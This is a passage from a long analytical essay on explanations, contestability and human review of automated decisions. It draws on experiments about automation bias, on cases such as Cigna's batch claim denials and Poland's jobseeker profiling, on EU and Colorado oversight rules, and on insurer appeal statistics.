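Eight people felt that they understood an explanation that had no real content. The groups were too small to show that the empty explanation worked better than the full one, but there was no sign that real content helped. The app was also a mock-up, so even the full explanations described calculations that it never made. All the participants had a background in IT, and a disappointing lunch does much less harm than a lost benefit.

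Later experiments had mixed results on how easily misleading explanations fool people. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi (2024) reports that misleading explanations of an unreliable system's predictions raised both trust in the system and agreement with it. The 162 participants in that experiment did a task in which they could hardly tell whether a prediction was right.

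One possible reason for the difference is that people have their own opinions about songs and can compare an explanation with them. Ms Dunne has no opinion about what a score of 87 should mean, so almost any explanation of it might satisfy her. But she knows her own wage better than the agency does. An explanation is harder to use as a placebo when it includes a fact the reader can check, such as her wage.

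Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments compare explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation. Without the empty explanations, researchers cannot tell whether people responded to the content of an explanation or just to its presence.

### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Companies can now have a language model write a paragraph to go with each chart. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people explanation charts from seven decision scenarios, with and without text written by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On five-point scales, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher when the charts came with text. Both ratings improved in all seven scenarios, and people with the least experience of such charts gained most. Yurrita and colleagues had similarly found that explanations helped most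 among people who knew little about AI.

These results extend the older finding that explanations improve ratings, but they do not show that the new text improved anything else. The researchers did not test whether people read the charts correctly, and they compared the text with no text, not with a paragraph that explained nothing. Their analysis suggests that trust rose because people felt they understood more. That feeling would be a good reason for trust if it was accurate, but eight of the ten people given Eiband's empty explanations had it too.

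The latest evidence on counterfactual explanations is mixed. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found higher trust and perceived understanding when people could interact with counterfactuals than when they read a fixed explanation, although interaction sometimes took more mental effort. But in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), participants assessing loan applications understood counterfactuals less well than explanations based on the applicant's features. Counterfactuals may be more useful to applicants, who can act on them, but the second study cannot show this because its participants acted as lenders.

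Experts doubt that the common displays would satisfy European law. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a small majority of experts thought that explanations from SHAP, a tool that divides a score among its factors, gave too little information about the reasons for a decision. The experts split evenly on whether such an explanation would let someone contest the decision. They agreed more strongly that it would not let anyone check whether the decision complied with other laws, such as lending laws.

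### What people say they need in order to contest

In 2019, the Australian government asked for comments on draft ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should be able to challenge an algorithm's decision. In *Conceptualising Contestability*, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) analysed the 65 published submissions that discussed the subject. According to these submissions, people need to know that an organisation has made a decision and that they can contest it. They also need an explanation, a clear route to a review, and a process that is affordable and easy to use. Many submitters wanted a human to carry out the review.

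The submissions contained little about what the explanation should include. Most came from companies, universities and associations, and only six from individuals, so they are better evidence of what organisations expect to provide than of what refused applicants want. Lyons and colleagues also report a warning from an Australian information commissioner's office that a counterfactual explanation is unlikely to contain enough information to contest a decision in court.

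In a preliminary study by Yurrita and colleagues, 58 people compared five explanations of a refused home loan. When asked which two would best support a challenge, participants most often chose the one that combined the factors' influence with counterfactuals (29% of choices). Nearly half said they would contest the factors or their weights, and ten said they would contest the use of AI itself. Participants judged which explanations looked useful, but did not have to build a challenge from them.

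In 21 interviews with people who had rented out their homes, Yurrita found that, in addition to a document, they wanted help making sense of the decision, support in contesting it and clarity about who was responsible. A phone line answered by someone with access to the file might help people make sense of a decision more than a longer letter would.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that people need both a description of how a system reached its result and a justification, which sets out why the institution thinks it is right to decide this way, including its goals and values. Their two examples concern a system that Austria's employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. One lists arguments for and against the view that a wrong rating could harm someone, and the other lists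 the ethical principles behind the project.

*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, 2023) similarly argues that people need to know why an organisation built and adopted a system to contest its decisions. Neither paper tests this in an experiment.

The distinction is useful because people contest different things. A justification helps someone who objects to a rule, such as the income averaging behind Robodebt, but it would not help Ms Dunne, who accepts the income limit and needs to see two payroll entries. Kolářová and Schmude also hope that justifications will make unfavourable decisions easier to accept. That is desirable when the decision is right, but an agency could use a persuasive account of its values to make a wrong refusal easier to accept.

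Information can be useful without being a description or a justification. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) gives the example of how uncertain the model was about a particular case, which could help someone argue for a different decision.

### Choices about the display

The evidence on how long explanations should be is mixed. In the preliminary loan study, 43% of people preferred the combined explanation overall, the fullest of the five. In the main experiment, 51 of the 134 people who got an explanation wanted more information about the process or the system, while 23 warned that more information could make the explanation harder to understand. A short answer at the top with the detail below would suit both groups, though the study did not test that layout.

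The order of reasons probably matters, since people are likely to act on the first one they read, but neither Binns and colleagues nor Yurrita and colleagues varied it. The evidence against comparison cases is clearer. People disliked them when they also saw other styles, and a comparison with a similar stranger does not let the reader check her own record. Interactive explanations look promising for people who want to explore what would change a decision, but a tool that lets Ms Dunne vary her income is useful only if it first shows her the $2,620.

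Reading level may be the largest gap in this research. Yurrita and colleagues recruited people with high proficiency in English, 60% of whom had a university degree. Many welfare claimants read less easily and might not understand a letter that worked for these participants. An agency should test its letter with its own claimants before relying on these results.

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Behind the Feed*, recorded 210 labels, menus and notices that six social media apps used to explain or disclose their decisions about posts and advertisements. Only 18% appeared beside the post or advertisement. Reaching an explanation took a median of two actions if it was in a menu, four if it was on a settings page and five if it was in a policy document. Only 14% linked to a record that could help someone check the claim, and 5% offered a way to contest the decision. The apps offered a way to contest in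 31% of cases when they moderated content and in 2% when they recommended it.

### How a display can mislead

Some displays are designed to make an explanation hard to find or use. This is obstructive design, often called a dark pattern, which makes a right harder to use than it needs to be. *Dark Patterns of Explainability, Transparency, and User Control for Intelligent Systems* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2019) describes how companies could apply it to explanations. They could bury the useful line in pages of technical text, spread the details over many links, or put the explanation deep in a user's profile. They could also switch explanations off by default, or start a countdown beside a booking so that the customer stops reading.

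An explanation's wording can mislead without being false. Chromik and colleagues give the example of an explanation that attributes a recommendation to "factors such as" a few harmless ones, which leaves room for a sensitive factor the company prefers not to mention. A benefits letter that begins "We considered information including your household size" would mislead in the same way if the payroll record had decided the case.

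Their list adapts known tricks in interface design, so it shows what companies could do, not how often they do it. The counts by Guo and Wei come closer to showing what companies actually do, but a long path to an explanation does not prove bad intent. A team may put explanations on a settings page because nobody asked for them to go anywhere else. The user has to take the same number of steps whatever the team intended, so a regulator would do better to count steps than to look for a motive.

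### From invented cases to real refusals

Participants in the experiments by Binns and Yurrita judged decisions about somebody else. Yurrita and colleagues chose this design to exclude people's tendency to rate a process as fairer when they personally win. A real applicant who is refused is subject to that tendency, and may also be angry or short of money. The experiments are therefore better evidence of which of two explanations people prefer than of how fair a real refusal will seem.

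The experimental setting also removes most of what makes it hard to contest a decision. Participants in the Kim experiment did not have to find old payslips, miss work to make a phone call or decide whether an appeal was worth the trouble, and half of them finished in under eight minutes. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their participants could not appeal or ask for a human review, although people often can in real life.

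The most serious gap is that neither experiment included a wrong refusal, so neither could measure whether participants could contest one successfully. Truss and colleagues likewise measured only ratings. Arunkumar V tested whether following an explanation would reverse a refusal, but did not involve human readers. Research on people who make decisions with AI gives little reason to assume that explanations that improve ratings also help people detect mistakes. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl (2023), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that explanations changed how fair people thought a system was but did not help them tell its correct recommendations from its wrong ones.

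Designers can reasonably conclude from these studies that people want reasons and a way to object, that merely mentioning human oversight will not reassure them, and that explanations comparing them with strangers are a poor choice. High ratings don't show that an explanation will help people overturn wrong decisions. To find that out, designers have to count how many wrong decisions are corrected.

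Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 100 people. With its current letter, 60 of them spot the mistake, 30 of those object and 25 win. A clearer letter might help 80 people spot the mistake, and if the same proportions then objected and won, about 33 would get their benefit. If the agency instead kept its current letter but made objecting so easy that 48 of the original 60 did it, 40 would win. These numbers are invented, but an agency could collect real ones by sending two versions of its letter at random and having independent staff recheck a sample of refusals from each group. The sample would have to include uncontested refusals, because people who get a reassuring but useless letter may not realize that their refusal was wrong. The agency should also count objections to correct refusals, because a letter that made everyone object would lead to more mistakes being caught but overwhelm the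 staff who review the objections.

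## What the reviewer sees

If nobody contests a wrong refusal, it never reaches the staff who handle objections, so only the official who confirms it can catch the mistake. Ms Dunne's reviewer had forty files to clear in an eight-hour day, or twelve minutes for each, which is long enough to open a payroll record and notice two identical wages. But his screen showed him the score before any evidence and made agreeing quicker than disagreeing.

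People who work with a machine's advice in this way are prone to automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students watched gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had only the gauges. When the aid gave a wrong instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

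Ms Dunne's reviewer made the latter kind of mistake, following a wrong recommendation when correct evidence was available. An official can also miss something, such as an allowance the claimant qualified for, because the software never showed it. An override button doesn't help in that case, because the screen shows no recommendation to disagree with.

### Explaining only the disagreements

The UK Home Office, which runs the immigration system, has used a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) since about 2019. Eastern Eye (2024) reports that IPIC suggests actions on migrants' cases, including enforcement against adults and children. According to training materials that the campaign group Privacy International obtained, it also makes recommendations about bail conditions and the status of EU citizens. Officials have to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but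 not for accepting one.

Asking officials to explain their overrides helps an agency see where its software goes wrong. But an official with a full queue must then spend extra time whenever she disagrees with the software, and she also puts her name to a judgment that a supervisor may question. If the agency asked for a sentence whether she agreed or disagreed, it could collect the same information without favoring agreement. Colorado's Attorney General proposed something close to this in August 2026 for reviews that rejected applicants request. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the reviewer's file would have to include a written justification whether she approved, modified or overrode the output.

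The British government tells critics that IPIC makes the work more efficient by guiding caseworkers on what to do first. Privacy International was not persuaded, and its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* sets out a formal complaint of August 2025 that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. The complaint went to the ICO, the UK's information regulator. In a separate, earlier ruling on a freedom of information request about the tool, the ICO had let the Home Office withhold some passages under an exemption that protects immigration controls.

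The rule on explanations shows which way the design pushes officials, but not how strongly. Estimating the strength would mean comparing how often they reject a recommendation with how often they would do so if agreeing took as much effort as rejecting.

### One override in 170

From 2014, software in Poland's employment offices sorted unemployed people into three profiles, using their registration data and interview answers. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. The ministry presented the software as support for counsellors, who could override the result. Official figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, showed that counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases.

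Reviewers of a nearly perfect system should seldom overrule it, so a low rate does not by itself show that review is failing. But the rate limits how many mistakes the counsellors could have corrected. If the software had put 5% of people in the wrong group, counsellors would have corrected fewer than one in eight of those errors, even if every override had been right. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, attributed the low rate to lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective.

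The official count probably missed some disagreement. In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some counsellors influenced the profile by adjusting the answers they entered. This may have helped the person at the desk, but it left the ministry with records in which the software and the staff seemed to agree. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal objected to how the government had authorised the data collection.

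### Fifty claims in ten seconds

At Cigna, an American health insurer, doctors could refuse claims in batches. The company's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, checks whether Cigna accepts the diagnosis on a claim for the treatment. In 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, reported from internal spreadsheets that Cigna's doctors had used the system to refuse 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Fifty claims took about ten seconds, and Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* quotes a former Cigna doctor as saying, "We literally click and submit."

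At 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 refusals would take doctors 100 hours. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), one medical director rejected 60,000 claims in a month, which would take 20 hours at that pace. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but the screen let doctors refuse a claim without opening the file.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and described PxDx as a way to pay routine claims faster by automatically approving those with the correct diagnosis codes. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, it added that the review happens only after treatment, so the system does not deny anyone care. ProPublica responded that its story had described refusals of payment, not of care. Cigna's point about timing is irrelevant to whether a doctor considered the claims,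 though it matters to patients, some of whom still faced unexpected bills.

Cigna could also argue that a simple mismatch of codes wastes a doctor's attention. If so, the honest design is to let the software refuse the claim, tell the patient that software refused it, and make it easy to send a corrected code. Putting a doctor's name on a batch of refusals suggests a medical judgment that nobody made, and it may also be unlawful. Patients sued in California, where the law requires insurers to review cases individually, and the dispute is partly about whether a person must do that review or an algorithm can.

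Batch approval is much less risky for decisions in people's favour. If Cigna's doctors had approved 300,000 routine claims with a click, the company might have overpaid on some, but no patient would have received a bill because of it.

### Warnings on a risk score

Courts have tried adding text to what the decision-maker reads. When Wisconsin's supreme court allowed risk scores at sentencing in *State v. Loomis*, it required reports containing a score from COMPAS, the commercial tool in the case, to warn the judge that:

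- the company treats the method as a trade secret;
- the scores rest on data about groups, and cannot identify a particular person who will reoffend;
- nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's own population;
- some studies had questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- its makers developed it for correctional decisions such as treatment and parole, not for sentencing.

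Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, rejected the best-known finding of racial bias and argued that a given score meant a similar likelihood of reoffending for Black and white defendants. Given this dispute, a judge who reads in the warning that some studies have raised questions does not know whether to lower a score of 8 to 7, to 4 or not at all. A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* similarly criticised the court, arguing that the warnings do not convey how strong the criticisms are and do nothing about the pressure on judges to use the scores.

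The warnings are also the same for every defendant. A judge who has read the same five sentences two hundred times has probably stopped reading them. A warning that payroll databases sometimes contain duplicates would have done little to help Ms Dunne's reviewer, but a message that these two employers had reported exactly the same wage would have pointed him to the mistake.

### Experiments on the order of the screen

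The simplest change is to hide the score until the reviewer has reached a view. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024). Participants judged a series of defendants and saw advice from a supposed AI system either before or after giving their own judgment. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it first.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several such designs in *To Trust or to Think*. In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. Some designs showed an AI suggestion with an explanation or with how certain the AI was. Others made it harder to agree without thinking, by asking people for their own answer first, making them wait for the suggestion, or showing it only if they clicked for it. The researchers call these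 "cognitive forcing" designs. People who used them followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the simple explanations, though they still followed some.

The designs that reduced this over-reliance most also got the worst ratings from the people who used them. An agency that asks its staff which screen they prefer may therefore choose the one that lets the most errors through. On average, the forcing designs helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't, so an agency can't assume its staff will benefit equally.

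Explaining the model to the reviewer seems a less promising remedy. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran pre-registered experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model used either two or eight facts about each flat. Some participants could see how much it added for each room or square foot, while others saw only its prediction.

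People who saw a simple model's workings got better at predicting its output. They did not follow it any more closely when it was right, and they were worse at correcting it when it was badly wrong. In one test case, the model greatly overpriced a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the extra numbers seem to have distracted people from the odd bathroom count. When the researchers drew attention to unusual flats, the disadvantage mostly disappeared.

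The bar chart that Ms Dunne's reviewer sees on his screen might do similar damage. It shows him several facts about the score and keeps his attention on the score.

### When a person makes the result worse

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI system. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something showed more promise. Neither explanations nor statements of the system's confidence made a reliable difference.

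Even a competent reviewer can reduce the number of correct decisions. Suppose that software makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. The reviewer corrects four of the ten mistakes, but she also overturns five correct recommendations because something in the file looked odd to her. That leaves 89 correct decisions, one fewer than without her review.

The meta-analysis also found that combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI on their own, and to lose when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Ms Dunne's reviewer may be much worse than the software at predicting fraud across thousands of claims, yet better at recognising one job listed under two names. An agency could have him look for such duplicates without asking him to second-guess the software's fraud predictions.

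The average is also not enough to decide whether to keep a reviewer, because the researchers compared performance on whatever measure each experiment used, and most of these count every error equally. An agency may reasonably accept five more mistaken approvals if four fewer families wrongly lose their rent support. It should state that choice openly and set up the screen to match, for instance by sending only proposed refusals for close review.

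### Results from 2025

The bias persists in recent work with more realistic tasks and stronger models. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. People who had no AI, or an AI without racial preferences, picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the biased advice even though they thought it poor or unimportant. An interface can therefore pass on nearly all of the software's bias even when the recruiter officially makes every choice.

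Training does not reliably prevent this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using AI, including how to assess its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, even though they knew about the risk, had time to think and were working within their own profession. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors were better off with the tool.

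### A different screen for the same official

These results suggest a better screen for Ms Dunne's case. It would open with the application form and the payroll records side by side, and ask the reviewer to enter the monthly income he finds. He would have to add $1,310 and $1,310 to get $2,620. The screen would show the score and the recommendation only after he entered the income. It would not preselect an outcome, and it would require one line of reasons whether he refused or approved.

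If this took two extra minutes a case, he would need another 80 minutes a day to review his quota of forty, so the agency would have to lower the quota. It could save most of that time by using the longer process only for recommended refusals. If ten of the forty cases were recommended refusals, he would need 20 extra minutes.

The agency would also have to check that the new screen worked. Airport security services test baggage screeners by occasionally projecting the image of a weapon onto an X-ray of an ordinary bag. A welfare agency could similarly add invented claims containing known errors to the queue and count how many its reviewers catch. This count is better evidence than an override rate, which rises whenever reviewers disagree with the automated decision, even if they are wrong. The agency could also use the test to compare two screens before choosing one.

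### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies government algorithms, doubts that better interfaces can make human oversight work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examines 41 policies that require some form of it. Some prohibit decisions made by software alone, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require that human involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which people mostly cannot do. In the research he reviews, people struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and often override it when they shouldn't.

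Green argues that the rules are worse than useless because they make a flawed system acceptable. An agency that could never get approval to let a faulty model cut benefits by itself can adopt the same model by having an official sign each case. When the model makes a mistake, the agency and the vendor can blame the official, even though she had neither the time nor the information to find it.

Green therefore wants to move the burden from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using any algorithm for that decision and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it. Under this approach, Cigna's 1.2 seconds or Poland's 0.58% would be grounds for withdrawing a system rather than reminding staff to pay attention.

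The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price think this undervalues what people do in such systems. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), they describe several roles besides correcting mistakes. A person can also justify a decision, slow a process down, keep it going when the software fails, or treat the affected person with dignity. An official who is bad at spotting errors may be good at some of these, so an experiment on accuracy does not show that she serves no purpose. The three scholars agree with Green that merely requiring a human achieves little, and argue that lawmakers should specify what the person is there to do and regulate the person and the software as one system.

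Johann Laux is similarly sceptical in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), but stays closer to existing law. He proposes designing oversight on the assumption that overseers may themselves be mistaken or biased, with safeguards such as shared decisions, limited terms and outside scrutiny.

Green has the stronger argument when an agency answers complaints about accuracy by pointing to the reviewer. If the agency claims that officials catch the model's mistakes, it should have to report how many they catch. His critics are right that removing the reviewer would not help someone like Ms Dunne, because the software would just refuse her sooner. His remedy also requires a legislature or agency willing to reject software it has already paid to develop. The practical question is whether the law can make an organisation prove that its reviewers actually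 review decisions, and two recent attempts to do this take very different approaches.

### Interface tools in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is unusual in regulating the screen itself. The provider of a high-risk system must design it, with "appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can effectively oversee it. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for problems;
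- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article names as automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

The provider can build these measures into the product or tell the deployer what to put in place. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements do not apply before December 2027.

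A provider could satisfy a weak reading of Article 14 with the screen that Ms Dunne's agency already uses. The reviewer can override the recommendation, and a training slide could tell him about automation bias. The article does not regulate whether the score comes before the file, which option takes more clicks or how many cases he can approve at once. A stricter reading would rely on the word "effectively". If tests showed that reviewers using this screen missed nine out of ten planted errors, the provider would struggle to claim that those reviewers could effectively oversee the system.

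In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act concentrates on making overseers aware of automation bias and pays too little attention to its causes in the system's design and the working conditions around it. Qazi's trial supports this argument, since the doctors in it had been taught to be wary. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards that will accompany the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. Those standards would be the natural place for a rule on the order in which information appears on the screen.

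Since the *SCHUFA* ruling, a company that relies heavily on a score cannot avoid European privacy law's rules on automated decisions just by having an employee click a button afterwards.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado makes the employer, bank or landlord prove that its reviewer did something. The state's Act applies only if the software "materially influences" a decision, so a company whose staff really decide for themselves has no duty to tell applicants about the tool or offer them another review. These duties therefore depend on how a company shows that a score did not matter. The Attorney General adopted rules on this question on 19 November 2026, though they are not yet final. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026), so they apply to bank staff who act on scores for existing customers.

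The adopted text appears in an article for recruiters by Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. Under Rule 6.2, software is presumed to have influenced a decision if it produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process". The company can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided. The evidence that Staney lists is that this person:

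- independently reviewed or analysed substantial information other than the software's output;
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so;
- had the authority to conduct a review of their own;
- had the subject-matter expertise for it.

Evidence that the employer made a decision inconsistent with the output also counts.

Rule 6.3 applies this to hiring. A manager looks at work samples, interviews each candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The law still presumes that the score had a material influence, because the manager saw it while deciding. The employer can probably rebut the presumption if it has evidence of the manager's review. The employer could not rebut it if the manager had hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

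Ms Dunne's reviewer would fail the test. He saw the 87, opened neither wage record and agreed with the recommendation. He might have had the authority and expertise to disagree, but the agency could not prove that he reviewed the case independently, because he did not. Cigna's doctors would also fail, simply because they spent so little time on each case.

### What changed after August

The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered the public two versions of its proposal. Under the stricter version, a score fell outside the law only if its effect on the outcome was trivial or incidental, while under the more lenient one it could fall outside if other information played a significantly larger role. Crenshaw, for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the Attorney General's choice of the lenient version in the October draft, and the adopted list of evidence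 resembles that version.

Neither August version included the requirement of enough time. It deals directly with the problem at Cigna, and Staney points out how awkward it is for recruiters. Employers bought ranking tools to help staff get through candidates faster, and that speed is now evidence against them.

Both August versions presumed influence only if the decision was consistent with the software's output. Crenshaw objected when this condition survived into October. A trained reviewer who independently reaches the tool's conclusion would trigger the presumption just by agreeing, which in the Chamber's view confuses correlation with causation and punishes accuracy. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, the presumption depends on whether the deployer reviewed the output, and a decision that goes against the output is one way to rebut the presumption. This suggests agreement is no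 longer a condition, though the stricter August version contained both provisions.

The Chamber is right that when a manager's decision matches the score, nobody can tell from the match alone whether the score caused the decision. But the employer controls the screen and can record what its managers opened and when, while an applicant can do neither. The experiments also make it more reasonable to assume that the score influenced the manager. Wilson's participants followed biased recommendations even when they rated those recommendations poorly, so a manager's sincere statement that she ignored the score is weak evidence that she did.

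One useful idea in the strict version was to let a company rebut the presumption by showing that the decision-maker had recorded a judgment before the software's output became available. Agudo and Buçinca tested this order, and a system can log it automatically. The evidence in Staney's account is easier to fake. A log can show that a manager had a file open for six minutes, but not that she read it, and a vendor could sell a screen that opens each file, runs a timer and inserts a paragraph of reasons for her to sign.

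California's rules, which start on the same day, define the reviewer's job similarly. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, a human counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. A business whose reviewers meet that test is outside the rules on automated decisions.

Both August versions in Colorado also confirmed that the Act excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or present information for a human reviewer. That exclusion is sensible for a tool that sorts documents by date. But a language model that condenses a forty-page file into one paragraph determines what the reviewer will know. If it leaves out the letter from Ms Dunne's school about its new payroll contractor, the reviewer cannot give it any weight, however independent he is.

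Rebutting the presumption also disadvantages the applicant. A manager who studied the work samples properly may still have read them more critically after seeing a low score. If the employer can prove that she did her own review, it does not have to tell the applicant about the score, so he will not know to ask whether it was based on someone else's record.

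## The route to an appeal

An applicant who learns about the score still has a lot to do before anyone corrects the decision. Ms Dunne has to see the letter, understand what might be wrong, file an objection in time and send a payslip. The objection then has to reach an official who can reverse the refusal and does so. Finally, she has to learn the outcome, because she must accept an approval within two weeks and will miss that deadline if the approval goes to an inbox she never opens.

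An appeal is therefore a chain, and the number of mistakes it corrects is a product:

$$C = W \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

Here *W* is the number of wrong decisions, *C* is the number corrected, and each *p* is the share of people reaching a step who get past it. The shares multiply, so if 80% of people get past each of the six steps, only 26% reach the end.

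### Ten thousand wrong refusals

Suppose that Ms Dunne's agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. The figures below are invented, and each design change improves only its own step.

| Step | Share who pass | People left | Design change | New share | Corrected with this change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See the notice | 80% | 8,000 | Text message as well as a letter | 92% | 918 |
| Understand what may be wrong | 50% | 4,000 | Print the income figure and its sources | 80% | 1,277 |
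| File | 40% | 1,600 | Accept objections by phone or reply slip | 60% | 1,197 |
| Supply evidence | 70% | 1,120 | Agency asks the employer itself | 90% | 1,026 |
| Reach someone who can and does reverse it | 75% | 840 | Independent reviewer with enough time | 90% | 958 |
| Learn the outcome | 95% | 798 | Start payments automatically | 100% | 840 |

The original process corrects 798 refusals, or about 8%. Printing the income figure increases corrections the most, by a factor of 1.6 (80% divided by 50%). The phone line and reply slip increase them by a factor of only 1.5, even though filing is the weakest step and has the most room to improve. An agency therefore needs to estimate how much it can improve each step, as well as find the step where it loses the most people.

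A better letter would probably help with later steps too. Someone who knows the agency counted her wage twice also knows which payslip to send, and has more reason to think objecting is worth the trouble. If the letter also raised filing to 50% and evidence to 80%, the agency would correct 1,824 refusals. With all six changes from the table, it would correct 3,577, but nearly two-thirds of the mistakes would remain uncorrected.

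If the agency made a tenth fewer wrong refusals and left the appeal process alone, about 920 fewer people would end up wrongly refused, compared with 479 fewer from the better letter alone. The agency could also use a successful appeal to find similar cases. If 2,000 of the refusals came from the same payroll duplicate, the agency could search its records after Ms Dunne's appeal and correct them all, including those of people who never opened their letters.

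### What American insurers report

Few organisations publish the numbers needed to fill in such a table, but American health insurers have to report some of them. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans for people covered by Medicare, the public programme mainly for those over 65. Patients in these plans often need the insurer's approval before treatment, known as prior authorization. According to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. Together, these shares mean that insurers reversed about 9.3% of all denials at least partly, and about nine in ten stood.

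The appeal rate is much lower for plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts about 85 million denied in-network claims and at least 262,982 appeals, about 0.3% of the denials. Insurers upheld 66% of the denials that people appealed, so appeals reversed roughly one denial in a thousand.

Part of the gap arises because the insurers are making different kinds of decision. The marketplace figures cover bills for care patients have already received, and 25% of the recorded reasons for denial were administrative, such as duplicate claims or missing information. Some of those denials cost the patient nothing. A Medicare Advantage denial can stop a treatment that a doctor has ordered, so both doctor and patient have a stronger reason to object. *Prior authorizations are variable across ACA marketplace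 plans* (2026) offers a closer comparison, summarising a later KFF analysis of requests for approval before treatment. Marketplace insurers denied an average of 18% of standard requests in 2025 and reversed an average of 43% of the denials that people appealed.

Many people also don't know that after an insurer upholds its own denial, they may be entitled to a review by an independent third party. In a 2023 survey cited by KFF, only 34% of marketplace enrollees knew about this right. Among insurers that reported at least ten such reviews, patients requested one after 4% of failed appeals. None of these data separate denials in which software played a part from the rest, so they don't show whether automation affected how many people appeal.

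### What a reversal rate leaves out

The people who appeal are not a random sample of those who were denied. They may have the clearest cases, the most at stake or a doctor's office that knows the forms. The 80.7% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of all denials that were wrong.

Of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage denials, patients appeal 115, and insurers reverse 93 of those. Nobody has reviewed the other 885 again, so the published figures fit any error rate from 9.3%, if all 885 were correct, to 97.8%, if none were. Even this range assumes that the appeals were decided correctly and that a reversal means the first decision was a mistake. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked required documents, which the doctor then supplied on appeal.

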